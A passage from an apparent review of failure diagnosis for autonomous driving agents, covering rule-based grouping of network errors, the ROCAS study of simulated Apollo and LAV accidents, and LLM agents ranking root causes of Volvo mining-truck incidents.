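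Varied images and correctly judged images both help to rule out coincidences. If every misjudged image happened to show a person with blue eyes, the resulting rule might wrongly include eye colour. Varied images make this less likely, and a blue-eyed person whom the network judges correctly is evidence against such a rule. In some regions described by the rules, the network's accuracy dropped by up to 80 percent. Retraining on images generated from the rules improved accuracy by up to 18 percentage points.

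SEDE suggests grouping the failures in an archive by the agent's internal response, then describing each group with rules about the settings. A rule can combine several settings, while an archive axis usually measures one feature. But a rule describes when a network fails, which is closer to a trigger than to a fault, so failures described by two different rules may still come from one weakness, as they did with the two triggers in the joystick study.

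### Changing the scene and then the software

Feng, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *ROCAS*, came closer to isolating causes by changing the scene and the driving software separately. They worked with 144 simulated accidents whose causes earlier studies had confirmed. Most involved Apollo, and the others involved LAV, a research system. For each accident, their program does the following:

1. It replays the accident and looks for the smallest change to the surroundings that prevents it, such as moving a truck or changing another car's speed.
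2. It compares the messages that the parts of the driving software exchanged in the accident with those in the safe run, and finds the part that first behaved differently.
3. It restores the original scene and looks for the smallest change to that part's configuration that prevents the accident.

The car must drive almost exactly as before until shortly before the accident. Otherwise the program could prevent any crash by keeping the car parked. Comparing the messages is also essential in practice, because Apollo has 1,114 configuration values, and a 12-hour search through all of them found nothing.

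The researchers sorted the accidents into 12 types by the car's behaviour, the outcome and the traffic situation. The table shows six of them.

| What the car did | Outcome and place | Change to the scene | Change to the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took a slow car for a stationary object | Collision, intersection | Other car's speed from 0.98 to 1.2 m/s | Speed below which a car counts as stationary, from 0.99 to 0.50 m/s |
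| Tried to overtake an oncoming truck while turning left | Collision, intersection | Truck turned and moved slightly | Minimum overtaking distance, from 10 to 40 |
| Wavered between overtaking and giving way | Collision, intersection | Other car moved by 0.7 m | Time margin for overtaking, from 3 to 2 |
| Failed to avoid a truck sliding on a wet road | Collision, intersection | Truck turned by 10 degrees | Safety margin, from 0.1 to 1.0 |
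| Took a red truck for a red light | Emergency stop, intersection | Truck removed | Braking threshold, from 0.10 to 0.20 |
| Obeyed a traffic light meant for another road | Emergency stop, while turning | Light changed from red to green | Braking threshold, from 0.10 to 0.90 |

The first four types all end in a collision at an intersection, but the program traced them to four different configuration values. An archive indexed by outcome and place would put them in one cell and keep only the worst. It would put the two emergency stops in different cells, although the same value controls both. Indexing by outcome and broad traffic situation can therefore group failures with different causes and separate failures with the same cause, even in real driving software.

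A trigger and a fault can match closely, as they did in the slow car's crash. The car was moving at 0.98 metres per second, just below the speed at which Apollo treats a car as stationary. Speeding the car up or lowering Apollo's limit prevented the crash. An archive with that car's speed as a setting axis could have shown that failures stopped near 0.99 metres per second, a strong hint about where to look in the software.

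The emergency stops also show a weakness in the repair test. LAV brakes when its estimated probability of needing to stop exceeds the threshold. Raising the threshold to 0.20 prevents the stop for the red truck but not the one for the wrong traffic light, which suggests that they have separate faults. But raising it to 0.90 would probably prevent both stops, which suggests a single fault. Either way, the vision network would still misread the scene. Feng and colleagues checked their changes on 200 slightly altered versions of the original runs, and more of the trips succeeded. Those runs were too similar to the accidents to show whether a car with a threshold of 0.90 would still stop at every real red light.

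The program found no faulty configuration value for two of the 12 types because the software lacked a necessary feature, such as a way to avoid cars coming from the side or behind. When the agent is a single neural network, the program can identify only the object that triggered the accident. Testers of such agents can still find triggers by changing the scene, but they need another method to find the fault inside the network.

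### Explanations checked against known fixes

Newer work uses language models to look for causes. In *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026) studied 12 past incidents with Volvo's driverless mining trucks. The causes of these incidents were known from later fixes. Several AI agents independently examined the vehicle's recording and the source code, using different methods. The system then ranked their explanations, giving more weight to those that several agents had reached.

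The incidents show that symptoms and causes can vary independently. Three came from the same kind of defect in how the software handled changes of state. Two of them left the truck standing still, while the third let it bypass a safeguard against rolling over. In another incident, the truck stopped at a ramp edge in some repeats of a test and drove onto it in others. A brief burst of speed had switched off the search for dangerous terrain. The same fault led to both a harmless stop and a dangerous manoeuvre under nearly the same conditions, and an outcome axis would probably have put them in different cells.

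The system's top three explanations included the correct file in 10 of the 12 cases, compared with 8 for a single agent using the same model. Two engineers from the driving-software team then compared the explanations with the known fixes. The first engineer accepted at least one of the three explanations in nine cases, and the second in only four. In three cases the system had found a correct file or module, but neither engineer accepted its account of what had gone wrong.

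Two engineers who knew the fix disagreed this often, so a researcher's impression from a few videos is weak evidence about causes. They disagreed mostly about how strict to be, though, since the stricter engineer accepted nothing the other rejected.

The analysis cost a median of $8.69 per incident, so examining 100 archived failures would cost less than $1,000 at that rate. Failures from a simulator should also be easier to investigate than the trucks' incidents, because a tester can rerun them. An AI agent could propose a cause for each cell, and the tester could then make the suggested repair and replay the whole archive to see which failures disappear.
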